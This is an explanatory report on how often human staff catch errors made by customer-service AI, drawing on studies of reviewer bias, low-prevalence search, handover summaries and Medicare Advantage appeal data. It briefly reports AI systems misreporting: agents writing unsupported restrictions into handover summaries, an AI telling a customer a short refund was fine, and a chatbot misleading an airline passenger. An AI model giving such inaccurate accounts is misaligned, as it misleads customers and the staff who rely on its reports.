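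People did better in a document-review task where the AI made its suggestions easy to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that cited the documents it relied on. Reviewers checked the paperwork in debt cases that a court could decide without hearing from the debtor. Those with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, worked 24% to 34% faster, and showed no sign of missing more problems. These figures compare people with and without the assistant, so they don't measure how often reviewers rejected its mistakes.

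Clinicians have been even more sceptical. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, several hospitals tried AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used. They had a strong reason to be careful, since a reply goes out under their name and a mistake could harm a patient. But the edits may often have been about tone or length (the drafts tended to be long), so a high editing rate doesn't mean clinicians caught most of the errors.

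None of these experiments measured how often customer-service staff spot wrong answers from a front-line AI, and this uncertainty substantially affects the capture rate. In the worked example, the rate would fall from 12.9% to 7.7% if staff corrected 45% of the errors they saw instead of 75%, and rise to 16.3% if they corrected 95%.

A monitoring program may report only that a chat is likely to fail, so the reviewer has to find an error that a complaining customer would have pointed out. Reviewers can miss a problem even more easily if the AI never mentioned it. *What is Human in Judgment?* tested only whether people follow wrong advice, so its low rates don't cover a reviewer who reads a polite, sensible chat and doesn't think to check whether the refund went out.

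### Time and pay

Checking takes time, and many companies judge their staff by how quickly they close cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make the experts give in to wrong advice more often, but when they did give in, their estimates were worse under time pressure.

Reviewers could miss many errors if a time limit keeps them from looking things up. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked drafts that each contained a planted error. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. People may behave differently, but a human reviewer who has time to check either the return policy or the payment record, but not both, will still miss errors that show up only in the other.

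*Counting the Bandages* also contains a simple rule for when a full check is worth the time. The model was told that a lookup takes 3 minutes and a missed error loses 10 hours. A full check of nine lookups takes 27 minutes, so checking everything saves time if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. A company can do the same calculation in money. If a full check costs $2 in staff time and a missed error costs $50, checking every case pays if more than 4% contain an error that staff would otherwise miss. In the worked example, 8.6% of the cases that reached staff contained an error, so full checks would pay if staff would otherwise miss at least half of those errors.

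The person checking may have no reason to follow that rule. Taobao paid its workers by the chat, so a careful check delayed their next fee. A bonus for quality partly corrected this in the chats that the AI could not take. Wang and colleagues describe no such bonus for the chats that the AI could take. Workers earned their fee for those chats whether they or the AI handled them, so on that description a supervisor earned no more for spending ten minutes on an angry customer than for leaving the AI alone.

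The flat fee could explain some of the weak effort after emotional escalations without any learned helplessness. Workers earned the same fee after technical escalations, where they tried harder, but an angry customer demands more work. The experiment didn't vary the pay, so it can't show how much this mattered. A company could pay extra for rescued chats, though it would have to watch for supervisors who take over chats that were going well.

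### What staff are allowed to fix

Staff can recognise an error and still be unable to correct it. Air Canada's representative agreed that the chatbot had misled Moffatt, but Moffatt got no refund until the tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

A more common limit may be that staff have to follow the same rules as the AI. Taobao's workers and its AI both used standard operating procedures, which are decision trees with set responses for each kind of problem. A worker can apply a procedure properly where the AI has misapplied it, but if the procedure itself is out of date, the worker will probably give the same wrong answer, and the customer will take it as confirmation.

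Wang and colleagues print one chat in which a worker corrected the AI's error. A customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598, and the AI replied that there was no issue with the refund. The customer kept asking where the money was. A worker took over, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest. The customer could see the shortfall, and the worker had the records and the authority to pay it.

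Customer service cannot fix some problems. The meal company's agents could give refunds and credits, but many repeat complaints had causes that neither would remove. One customer kept getting the wrong deliveries after the company opened a new distribution centre. The AI helped the agent find the cause, and the agent offered credits, which the customer said was "not a solution". Across repeat complaints, the AI's suggestions made agents faster and more informative but did not lead them to offer more solutions, and customers' moods barely improved.

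Compensation can also take the place of a correction. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated complaints and found that they often offered money before they understood what had gone wrong. Qwen3-32B offered the most compensation, 40% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but an AI judge gave it lower scores for how well it handled the complaints.

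Staff under pressure to close cases could fall into the same habit. Suppose the AI gave the customer with the broken lamp $20 instead of the $90 due under the policy. Another $10 in credit might end the complaint, and the company might record the case as corrected even though the customer is still owed $60.

None of these studies varied how much staff were allowed to refund, so there is no good estimate of how many corrections a lack of authority prevents. A company can make its own estimate by having staff mark every case where they agree the AI was wrong but aren't allowed to correct it. If most of those cases involve small sums, letting staff refund up to a fixed limit would be an easy fix.

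### Summaries written by the AI that made the error

Staff who take over a chat may read only a summary, and the AI that made the error may have written it. If the AI misunderstood the customer, its summary will probably repeat the misunderstanding. For example, a customer might write that a parcel arrived 12 days ago, and the AI might wrongly refuse the return as late and then summarise the chat as a request for a late return. A worker who reads only the summary will refuse the return again.

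Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured one kind of mistake in such summaries. AI agents worked on long tasks and wrote summaries for the next AI to continue from. At least 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's contained a restriction that nothing in the record supported. Unsupported permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. These are minimums because the AI readers that confirmed the mistakes checked only summaries that a set of rules had already flagged.

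The tasks were artificial and no human read the summaries, so the percentages may not carry over to customer service. The way the mistakes arose is more worrying. Most of the false restrictions in the development tests came after the agent had guessed, earlier in the task, that an action needed approval, and it then wrote the guess down as a rule. In customer service, the AI might wrongly assume that a refund needs a manager's approval and report this as fact, and a hurried worker would have little reason to question it.

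Chu replaced a vague sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval", with a sentence on where such requirements come from. On new tasks, this cut the share of summaries with a false restriction from 1.8% to 0.3% and barely changed the agents' requests for approvals that were required.

Doctors have had related problems with AI scribes, which are programs that write up a patient's visit. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed feedback in which users reported misspelled medicine names and diagnoses that conflicted with the visit or the patient's records. User feedback can't show how common these errors are, and it includes only those that someone noticed. A worker who takes over a chat usually wasn't following it, so they are less likely to notice an error in the summary than a doctor who was in the room with the patient.

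*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a handover include the original request word for word, what the AI has tried, why it is escalating, and its ideas for what to do next, labelled as suggestions. The exact wording is especially useful for catching errors, because staff can compare it with the AI's interpretation. Without the label, a worker might take "refuse the return" for a decision someone has already made.

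In a test by Ng and colleagues, AI agents also handled complaints much better when they had all the customer's information from the start than when they had to draw it out. The test didn't include human staff, but a worker who doesn't have to ask for the story again can spend more of the chat solving the problem.

A worker could read the full conversation in a minute or two, since a typical Taobao chat had seven rounds of messages, with about 200 words going to the customer. Staff also need the payment record on the same screen to catch refunds that the AI reported but never made.

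## How an AI front line changes the cases people review

The cases that reach staff are a poor sample of the AI's work. When a customer accepts the AI's answer, the conversation usually ends without anyone checking the answer. Staff therefore don't see most of the easy cases or the errors that customers believed. They get the requests the AI couldn't finish and the customers who objected, many of whom arrive later and angrier than they would have without the AI.

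Staff can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often the AI fails. Someone who deals with its angriest customers all day may think it fails constantly, but will rarely see the wrong answers that customers accepted. There may be many of these, since ChatGPT users showed no reaction to half of the failures even in longer conversations.

### Which cases the AI passes on

The selection differs by topic. Astvansh, in *Insights from Customers’ Chats with Bots and Human Agents*, studied chats at an American shoe retailer from September 2020 to August 2021. Customers began 438,712 of them with a basic chatbot, which passed 22% to a human agent. They mostly used the chat to ask about orders, coupons and products, but they particularly wanted a person for shipping and payment. An agent who saw only the transferred chats would get a distorted idea of what customers ask the bot. (The bot was much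 simpler than a current AI, so the 22% is no guide to transfer rates today.)

An AI that hands over cases when it is unsure also tends to give people a larger share of the kinds of case it has rarely seen. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of deciding which cases an AI should leave to a person. In one test on chest X-rays, a rare category made up 3.2% of the training images. When the AI passed on about a tenth of all images, it passed on 38% to 48% of those in the rare category. By the same logic, a shop's AI that has seen few warranty claims on refurbished phones will probably send a large share of them to staff.

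### Handling time and strain

Field data are mixed on whether cases take staff longer when an AI handles the front line, as they should if staff get the harder ones. Li, Cai and Liu (2025), in *Helper or Troublemaker?*, found that an AI front line at a large airline had no significant effect on the length of calls with staff. However, customers raised more new topics once they reached a person, and the effect on workload varied with the type of task. At a large Chinese telecom operator, calls with staff became longer after a voice AI replaced the keypad menu, and their number did not fall significantly.

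The average cost of a contact that involved staff also rose, from $6.70 in 2024 to $7.80 in Deloitte Digital's *2026 Global Contact Center Survey* (2026). Harder cases could explain part of the increase, but so could higher wages.

Most of the evidence on strain comes from interviews and expert opinion. A researcher interviewed by the DeGroote School of Business said that pushing customers towards chatbots produces angrier callers and more complex calls. Outsource Accelerator's *AI adds burden on customer service agents, experts warn* quotes a Deloitte consultant who describes support teams handling "edge case after edge case after edge case". It also cites Gartner research in which 60% of workers didn't want more complex tasks, but that figure doesn't measure how many had been given them.

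An AI can add work even when it only assists staff. The 13 call-centre workers interviewed for *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) had less to type and memorise during calls, but they also had to learn and comply with the system, and they felt a psychological burden.

Taking away routine work also has benefits. Li and colleagues found that customers at the airline became less likely to complain, although some may not have noticed the AI's errors. Taobao's workers earned slightly better ratings in the chats they still handled entirely themselves. People may also prefer the harder cases. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and more satisfied with the task when they got the cases an AI had passed on than when they got a random selection.

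According to Deloitte Digital, leaders of the contact centres that use AI most were 74% more likely to report lower staff turnover than leaders of those that use it least. This is weak evidence that AI reduces turnover, because Deloitte sells advice on adopting AI, and a well-run centre might both keep its staff and adopt AI early. The effect on staff probably depends largely on what a company does with the time the AI saves. They may well like the change if they get longer for each hard case, but probably won't if they have to handle as many cases as before.

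### Fewer errors, almost as many disputes

As the AI improves, a smaller share of the disputes that reach staff will be justified. The table shows what staff would see from 100,000 conversations at three error rates if customers disputed 20% of the AI's errors and 8% of its correct answers. The inputs are invented, and the example leaves out monitoring.

| AI error rate | Justified disputes | Unjustified disputes | Share justified | Errors nobody disputes |
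|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 7,600 | 11.6% | 4,000 |
| 2% | 400 | 7,840 | 4.9% | 1,600 |
| 1% | 200 | 7,920 | 2.5% | 800 |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the AI makes 80% fewer errors, but disputes fall by less than 6%, from 8,600 to 8,120. A reviewer who handles 40 disputes a day would see about one justified dispute a day instead of four or five.

The real shares could be higher or lower. If a better AI makes subtler mistakes, customers might dispute only 10% of them. At the lowest error rate, 1.2% of disputes would then be justified. If customers also trusted the AI more and disputed only 4% of its correct answers, the justified share would return to 2.5%.

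A reviewer who rejected every dispute without reading it would be right 88.4% of the time at the highest error rate and 97.5% at the lowest. A company that scores reviewers on overall accuracy would therefore rate this reviewer highly, even though they never correct an error. It should measure accuracy separately for justified and unjustified disputes.

Customers would still be better off with the improved AI, even if reviewers became much less careful. Suppose reviewers correct 75% of justified disputes when the AI's error rate is 5%, but only 50% when it is 1%. The capture rate falls from 15% to 10%, but uncorrected errors fall from 4,250 to 900. The danger is that the company keeps citing the old capture rate, or gives the AI riskier work because it thinks people are catching the mistakes.

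### Why reviewers may side with the AI

People often miss things that they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives the results of the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first showed this effect. People missed 7% of the targets when a target appeared in half of the searches, and 30% when one appeared in 1% of them.

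*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, there was no reliable change in people's ability to tell them from other objects, but people wanted more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, and no smaller for radiologists and baggage screeners than for novices. A reviewer with the same bias would understand the return policy as well as before but demand stronger proof from the customer.

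The effect may be smaller in real work. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, with smaller studies reporting larger shifts. The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and customer-service staff rarely find out whether they were right to reject a dispute.

Without feedback, the bias can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people counted more borderline cases as part of it. A reviewer who did this would start to uphold weak complaints.

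Pesenti and colleagues didn't find the low-prevalence effect either. They had 226 people sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, without feedback. People did worst on the common type, whereas the low-prevalence effect would make them do worst on the rare one. They correctly classified 62% of the smooth galaxies when those were nine tenths of the pictures, 72% when they were half, and 79% when they were one tenth.

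Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix of answers and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same one, as students do in multiple-choice exams. Staff who have worked on the same queue for months should know what mix to expect, so this doubt might fade.

None of these experiments tested disputes about an AI's answers. In a dispute, the customer has already pointed out the possible error, so the reviewer only has to decide whether to believe the customer. A bias against reporting rare targets seems likely to carry over to that decision, but the galaxy results are a good reason to measure the bias before trying to correct it.

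Seeing the AI get most answers right can also make reviewers trust it too much. In an experiment in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched for target letters using boxes that a mock AI had drawn around its suggestions. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall but accepted more of the wrong boxes.

Reviewers may be especially likely to accept an AI's mistakes when the AI is too strict. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 that was plainly wrong. The teachers could see which of the student's five answers were correct. Some saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told them that the mark came from a colleague or an AI.

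When the mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were further from the right one if they thought the low mark came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22%, although the raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the mark was too high, thinking it came from an AI made no clear difference. If reviewers in customer service behave the same way, they will correct an AI's wrong refusals less often than a colleague's.

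### What helps people catch rare errors

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only one attempt increased detection. It inserted bursts of searches in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also caused more false alarms.

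Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by planting known targets. Students did 250 searches, a tenth of which contained a target. When the researchers mixed in another 50 searches with known targets and feedback, the students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. Airport security already uses a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

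The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. In a later experiment, students looked for two letters and got better mainly at finding the one researchers had planted more often. A company that plants wrong refunds in its dispute queue shouldn't expect reviewers to get better at spotting wrong return periods.

Planting errors takes staff time. With an AI error rate of 1%, the company in the table would have to add 680 known errors to its 8,120 disputes for a tenth of the disputes in the queue to be justified. This would add about 8% more work, but the company would learn how many of the planted errors each reviewer misses.

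Adding reviewers may not help if they share a bias. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only a tenth of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and the majority vote of seven students missed more.

The arithmetic is simple. If each of three reviewers independently recognises an error with probability *p*, the majority recognises it with probability:

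*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.4, this is 35%, which is worse than a single reviewer. If one vote is enough to reopen the case, the chance of catching the error rises to 78%, but the company will also reopen more cases where the AI was right.

Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app. A fifth of the cells they had to label were cancerous. People missed fewer of these when half, rather than a fifth, of the images they got feedback on were cancerous, but they also raised more false alarms.

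Another remedy was to ask people for a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers adjusted these probabilities using images with known answers, first for each person and then for the group. When people did not get the more balanced feedback, this cut the group's miss rate from 28% to 9%, while false alarms rose to only about 3%. A company could ask reviewers how likely it is that the AI was wrong, and use planted errors to learn how much they underestimate that likelihood.

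The cause might also be inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion from an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, giving reviewers other work between disputes could help more than telling them to be careful.

### One mistake, thousands of customers

Staff make mistakes too, but different agents usually make different ones. Suppose a shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, and 3,000 customers a month ask about it. If one of its 30 agents misses the announcement, about 100 customers get the wrong answer. If nobody updates the help page the AI uses, all 3,000 get the wrong answer. A whole team can also make the same mistake, for example if its training manual is out of date, but an AI's errors normally spread this way.

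The human tier can't correct such an error if staff look up the answer on the same page. Giving staff an AI assistant could make this worse. An agent who doubts the 60 days might ask the assistant, which searches the same help pages and repeats the figure. The agent then seems to have two sources for it, but both rely on one outdated page.

In the earlier worked example, 860 AI errors reached staff, who corrected 75% of them, for a capture rate of 12.9%. Suppose 30% of those errors came from a page that staff also rely on, and staff corrected none of these. They would correct about 450 errors instead of 645, and the capture rate would fall to 9%. More training in using the help pages wouldn't change this. Staff need a source that the AI doesn't use, or at least the original policy with its date.

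People can also adopt an AI's bias as their own. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced this effect in experiments where non-experts did a simulated medical task. A warning is easy to add, but an agent can't learn from it which page is out of date.

Repetition makes an error easier to spot when complaints are viewed together. If 1% of the 3,000 misled customers complain, the shop gets 30 complaints. When 30 agents handle one each, each complaint looks like it came from a customer who misread the policy. Anyone who sorted the complaints by topic would see 30 people who all say the AI told them 60 days. At the same rate, the 100 customers misled by a single agent would produce about one complaint, too few to show a pattern.

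A repeated error is also easier to repair, because the shop can correct the page once and search its transcripts for everyone who got the old answer. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* makes the related point that doctors who treat patients under time pressure may not notice that an AI is malfunctioning, while the hospital or the developer can monitor many cases at once.

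This advantage depends on someone looking at the cases together and on at least a few customers complaining. If the AI tells thousands of passengers that they have no right to compensation and they all believe it, reviewers will have no complaints to sort.

### Do staff lose their skills?

Staff may lose skill when an AI handles the routine cases, but there is little evidence either way. Wang and colleagues raised this worry about workers who only supervise an AI, but their experiment at Taobao lasted 17 days and didn't measure skill.

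*Challenges for human oversight* mentions the same risk for doctors and suggests they might keep their skills if they also had to make their own assessment. In its experiment, requiring a separate assessment did not make doctors better at overseeing the AI. This weakens the case for having customer-service staff judge a request before they see the AI's answer.

The closest evidence from customer service concerns an AI that assisted staff. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) summarises a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 support agents. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the quality of the most skilled agents' work declined slightly. The researchers measured this decline while the agents had the assistant, so the agents may just have followed suggestions that were worse than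 their own ideas. To find out whether they had lost skill, researchers would have to measure their work after taking the assistant away.

The larger risk is probably that new staff never learn the routine work. An experienced agent who stops handling simple returns will still remember how they work, but a new agent whose first case is a disputed refund has no ordinary refunds to compare it with. Deloitte Digital reports that contact centres lost 38% of their employees on average in 2025. At that rate, fewer than a quarter of today's agents would remain after three years if everyone were equally likely to leave. But new employees are probably the most likely to leave, so more of the experienced ones should remain.

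A company could test whether this matters by randomly assigning half of its new agents to spend their first weeks on routine conversations that the AI would otherwise have handled, and starting the other half on disputes. After a few months, it could give both groups cases with the same planted errors and compare how many each group corrects.

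## What appeal figures in insurance and content moderation show

Few customer-service companies publish how often they change a decision after someone challenges it, but American health insurers and the large online platforms in the European Union have to. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a later reviewer changes. Some of the insurance data also include the number of decisions nobody appealed, so readers can work out how many mistakes the appeals could be catching.

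Appeals in insurance and content moderation should work better than complaints do in customer service, because people usually know about the decision. A patient normally finds out when an insurer refuses to pay for a scan, but a customer who was told the wrong return period may not find out that it was wrong. The patient still has to suspect that the refusal is wrong and decide to appeal.

Software makes only some of the first decisions, so the appeal figures don't isolate how well people correct an AI. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the records that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while X marked almost all of its decisions as manual. The researchers find X's labeling implausible because X also reported making practically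 all of its decisions on the day the content appeared. American insurers' totals don't show which denials involved software.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to appeal and bars platforms from deciding those appeals by automated means alone, but software can still do some of the work. A reversal therefore doesn't prove that a person caught a machine's mistake.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

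Medicare is the American government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now get their cover through private Medicare Advantage plans. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

KFF, a health-policy research organisation, gives the fullest count of these decisions in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, including requests they approved only in part, such as 10 therapy sessions out of 14. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and insurers overturned 80.7% of those (about 380,000) in full or in part. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials.

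Appeal and overturn rates varied widely among insurers. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of denials, while members of CVS's plans appealed 19.9%. Kaiser overturned 51.0% of the denials appealed to it, and Centene overturned 95.5%.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, with rates from 40% at Kaiser to over 90% at Centene. The average was 47% in privately run plans for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal Affordable Care Act marketplace.

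The later Medicare Advantage figure, 67%, leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by each insurer's membership, not by its number of appeals. The drop from 80.7% therefore doesn't mean that insurers became less willing to reverse themselves. The new reporting rules don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they receive, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% of denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

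### From an overturn rate to a capture rate

An overturn rate covers only the denials that people appealed. To estimate a capture rate, we also need to know how many of the other denials were wrong. Let *a* be the share of denials that people appealed, *o* the share of those that insurers overturned, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every reversal corrected an error, and every denial that survived an appeal was right, then:

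capture rate = *ao* / [*ao* + (1 − *a*)*u*]

In 2024, 11.5% of denials were appealed and insurers reversed 80.7% of those, so they reversed 9.3% of all denials (*ao*). If the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, appeals caught 11.5% of the errors. If 10% of the unappealed denials were wrong, appeals caught about 51%, and if none were, appeals caught every error. The published figures are consistent with all three cases.

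Nobody checked 3.6 million of the denials, so the 80.7% does not prove that an insurer's appeals process works or that insurers are wrong four times out of five. Either conclusion would require an assumption about the unchecked denials.

Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Appealing takes time and often a doctor's help, so patients with strong cases have more reason to do it. Unappealed denials would then be wrong less often than appealed ones, which would put the capture rate above 11.5%. But some patients with strong cases will be too ill to appeal, or will pay for the treatment themselves.

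Not every reversal corrects an error. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents the insurer needed. If the doctor sends a missing test result with the appeal, the insurer can be right both to refuse the first request and to approve the second. The same happens in customer service when a customer is refused a refund, then gets one after sending a photo of the broken lamp.

An insurer may also reverse a denial for tactical reasons. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss there lowers the plan's official quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to reverse the denials that are appealed. Government inspectors offer an explanation more favorable to insurers, that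 the prospect of outside review makes them check their denials more carefully. Either could help explain why the overturn rate is higher in Medicare Advantage than in Medicaid or marketplace plans, where no such review is automatic.

### What a random sample of denials found

Finding out how many unappealed denials are wrong requires checking some of them. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), reports such a check for 15 large insurers. Coding experts, and doctors where needed, reviewed a random sample of 247 prior authorisation denials from the first week of June 2019.

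An estimated 13% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Within three months, insurers had reversed some of these wrong denials, and the reversals amounted to 3% of all denials. Dividing 3 by 13 gives a capture rate of about 23%.

Most of these reversals followed an appeal, and insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed. The capture rate was still only about a quarter because most patients with wrong denials apparently never appealed.

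People appealed wrong denials more often than other denials. According to KFF, they appealed 7.5% of all denials in 2019. If nearly all the reversals in the sample followed appeals, they appealed roughly 20% of the wrong ones. This confirms that appealed denials are a poor guide to the rest.

The 23% is a rough figure. The reviewers objected to 33 of the 247 denials, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022), and 3% of 247 is about seven. For seven cases out of 33, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 39%, without accounting for how HHS OIG weighted its sample.

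Whether a denial was wrong is also open to dispute. HHS OIG judged the denials by the rules of traditional Medicare, but insurers may add clinical criteria within limits that the regulator had not clearly defined. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first. Medicare has no such requirement, but HHS OIG could not tell whether the regulator would have allowed the insurer to impose one.

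AHIP, the insurers' trade association, complained that the report gave a misleading impression, because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. It has a point that wrong denials are rare. If insurers deny 5% of requests and 13% of those denials are wrong, about one request in 150 is wrongly denied. But that rate doesn't measure how many of the wrong denials were corrected.

Even a corrected denial can do harm. A patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a CT scan while the provider appealed, although the original request contained enough information to approve it. This case counts towards the capture rate just as much as a denial that the insurer reversed the next morning.

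HHS OIG also sampled 183 denials of payment for care that patients had already received. It estimated that 18% were wrong, and that insurers had reversed a third of those within three months (6% of all payment denials). About two thirds of the errors remained, even though doctors and hospitals deal with insurers every day and have their own money at stake, and so might be expected to catch more errors than patients do.

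### A rough estimate for 2024

We can use the 2019 sample to narrow the range for 2024 if we assume unappealed denials were wrong about as often in both years. In 2019, about 10% of all denials were wrong and still uncorrected after three months. If nobody had appealed those, they made up about 11% of unappealed denials. Using 11% for *u* with the 2024 appeal figures gives a capture rate of about 49%.

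That estimate is probably too high, because it counts every reversal as a corrected error. In 2018, insurers reversed 86,193 of their 1.5 million prior authorisation denials on appeal, or 5.7%. In the 2019 sample, only 3% of denials were both wrong and reversed. The difference could be due to chance or to appeals that took longer than three months, but about half of the reversals could also have been for other reasons, such as new documents. If half of the 2024 reversals corrected an error, the capture rate would be about 32%.

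A reasonable guess for 2024 is therefore between a third and a half, which is better than either 11.5% or 100%. It could be well off, because the error rate comes from a small sample taken five years earlier. Since then, a rule has barred insurers from using stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare does, which should have prevented some wrong denials. Insurers have also adopted more software, and its effect on the error rate is unknown.

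### Care after a hospital stay

Two HHS OIG reports from June 2026 cover post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* deals with skilled nursing facilities. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* deals with long-term care hospitals, which treat people with several serious conditions, and inpatient rehabilitation, for example after a stroke. Both reports use decisions that 19 insurers made in June 2024.

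The table applies the formula to each kind of care. The last two columns make different assumptions about the denials that nobody appealed.

| Kind of care | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Capture rate if unappealed denials were wrong as often | Capture rate if 10% of them were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 11.5% | 51% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 36% | 67% |
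| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 31% | 66% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 18% | 68% |

The overturn rate was 36% for long-term care hospitals and 95% for skilled nursing, but their capture rates would be almost the same if 10% of unappealed denials were wrong. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, skilled nursing would have the lowest capture rate of the three, despite having by far the highest overturn rate. Overturn rates therefore can't be used to rank systems by how many errors they correct.

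Appeals were more common where the care cost more. According to KFF, traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital in 2023, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $16,000 for skilled nursing. This fits evidence from complaint surveys that people pursue expensive problems more often than cheap ones, although the patients also differed in how ill they were.

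The skilled nursing figures are the most worrying. Insurers denied about 13,500 requests, patients or providers appealed 2,445 of those denials, and insurers overturned 2,313, according to Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article. UnitedHealth received 42% of the appeals and overturned its denial in 99.7% of them, but the other insurers also did so in about 91% of theirs. Since nearly every appeal succeeded, it is hard to believe that nearly all of the roughly 11,000 requests that weren't appealed were weak.

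HHS OIG counted decisions for the 2026 reports but did not check whether the unappealed denials were right, so the reports don't show how many were wrong. It plans to review a sample of case files, which could provide that number. The insurers' representatives responded that the data are old and that plans have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorisations across all markets.

### Algorithms in the denials

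The contractor naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth, processed half of the requests for skilled nursing. HHS OIG found that it denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's Payer Issues, reports that naviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation.

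LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* blames naviHealth's algorithm, which it says the company uses to decide requests and lengths of stay. LeadingAge represents care providers, who lose money when insurers deny a stay. HHS OIG's stated concern was whether contractors receive enough training and oversight. Its figures compare companies, not decisions made with and without an algorithm. They also give little reason to single out naviHealth's method, since the overall overturn rate for skilled nursing was 95%.

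The best-known claim about this algorithm, that it has a 90% error rate, comes from a lawsuit. In 2023, the families of two UnitedHealth members who had died sued the company in Minnesota, alleging that it used the algorithm to override doctors. UnitedHealth denied that the tool makes coverage decisions. The plaintiffs based the 90% on how often denials were reversed on appeal. That would be the algorithm's error rate only if the appealed denials were typical of all denials and every reversal corrected a mistake the algorithm had made.

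The evidence that automation can increase denials is firmer. A UnitedHealthcare committee approved a model for automating authorisations after learning that it led to faster reviews and more denials. But some of the extra denials may have been correct, so this doesn't show how many errors the model made.

In the 2019 sample, HHS OIG traced the wrong denials of treatment mainly to insurers' own clinical criteria and to requests for unnecessary documents. A person or a program could make either kind of mistake. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because it had paid for a cane within the past five years. Another asked for records of a patient's earlier treatment that were already in the file.

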